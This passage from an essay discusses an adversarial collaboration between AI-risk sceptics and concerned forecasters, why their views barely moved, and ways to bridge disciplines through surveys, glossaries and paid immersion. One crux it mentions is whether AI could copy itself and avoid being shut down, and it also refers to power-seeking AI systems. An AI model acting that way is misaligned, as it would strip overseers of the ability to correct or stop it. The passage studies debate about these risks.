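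The two sides hardly changed their views, and many participants did not attribute their changes to the arguments they had heard. One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The institute expected one of its top cruxes to close only about 1.2 points of a 22.7-point gap between a typical pair.

The institute considered whether the groups had simply failed to understand each other, and found moderate evidence against it, since each could summarise the other's arguments well. A reader who commented on the post was less sure, because the concerned group began its own summary by saying that many things must go right for humanity to survive, and the sceptics' version left this out. The institute could have tested this with little effort by running an Imitation Game, in which concerned judges try to pick out the summary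 that a sceptic wrote.

If the institute is right, the disagreement has deeper causes than vocabulary. The sceptics began by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group began with the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. The concerned group was also more willing to trust a theoretical argument with many steps, whereas the sceptics wanted to see dangerous behaviour demonstrated. Eight weeks of reading and argument did not change these standards of proof. In this respect the exchange looks fractionated, because people learned one another's arguments but continued to differ.

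It is weak evidence about the wider debate, though. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, who already stated their beliefs as probabilities, and the project did not set out to include economists or historians. It is also not unusual for adversarial collaborations to end without anyone changing their mind. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of the scholars who had taken part in one reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% gave answers too complicated to classify. Some of the last group said the work had shown when each side's theory holds.

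### What might help, and what it would cost

Survey organisers could ask each discipline for forecasts in its own terms. They could ask economists about wages and output, and historians how long firms took to reorganise around earlier machines, without asking anybody when human-level AI will arrive. The adversarial collaboration supports this approach, because the questions that mattered most to each side were mostly different. The concerned group cared about progress in alignment research, and the sceptics about lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power. The main drawback is that nobody can say how far apart the groups are if they all answer different questions, so a survey would still need a few common ones. Historians might also decline to forecast at all.

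Publishing definitions with translations takes less work, since a few people from each field could draft a list in a few weeks. An entry for "fast takeoff" could give an economist's version, as a growth rate reached within a certain number of years, and list what that version omits, such as a catastrophe that comes before any growth. This would prevent some false agreements and pointless quarrels, but it would not end the main disputes. *Why They Disagree*, an analysis of arguments about AI risk on Lex Fridman's podcast, sorts the points of contention into definitions, facts, causes and moral premises, and a glossary can help only with definitions. The institute gave both of its groups the same definition of powerful AI, and they gave almost the same probability that it would arrive by 2100, but their probabilities of catastrophe still differed by about 20 percentage points.

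A good glossary could do some harm, because someone who has learned the definitions may stop asking questions too soon. Collins and Evans remark that a clear explanation of a science can leave readers feeling that they understand it when they do not.

The remaining option is to pay specialists to learn the other side's language by spending time among its speakers. The evidence for this is better. When Collins passed as a physicist, his colleague Robert Evans, who knew a lot about the subject but had not lived among physicists, took the same test and failed. The AIDS activists also learned by immersion, and they changed how researchers tested drugs. But immersion is slow. Collins has written that interactional expertise takes months or years, and his own test came after nearly a decade. If an economist's salary and expenses came to $150,000 a year, three years among forecasters would cost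 $450,000. That is a small sum for the largest funders of AI safety, but three years is a long time in a young economist's career, and economics journals may give her little credit for it.

The programme will widen the gap it was meant to close if AI companies and their donors pay economists to learn about AI, but nobody pays a forecaster to spend three years in an economics department or a historical archive. A university or a public research council would be a safer funder because it has less interest in which vocabulary prevails.

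Whoever pays the go-betweens could use the Imitation Game to test them. An economist who has spent three years among forecasters should be able to answer forecasters' questions competently. She should then answer questions as herself from economists who have never met her, alongside a forecaster posing as an economist. If the economists mistake her for the forecaster, she has come to think more like a forecaster than an economist.
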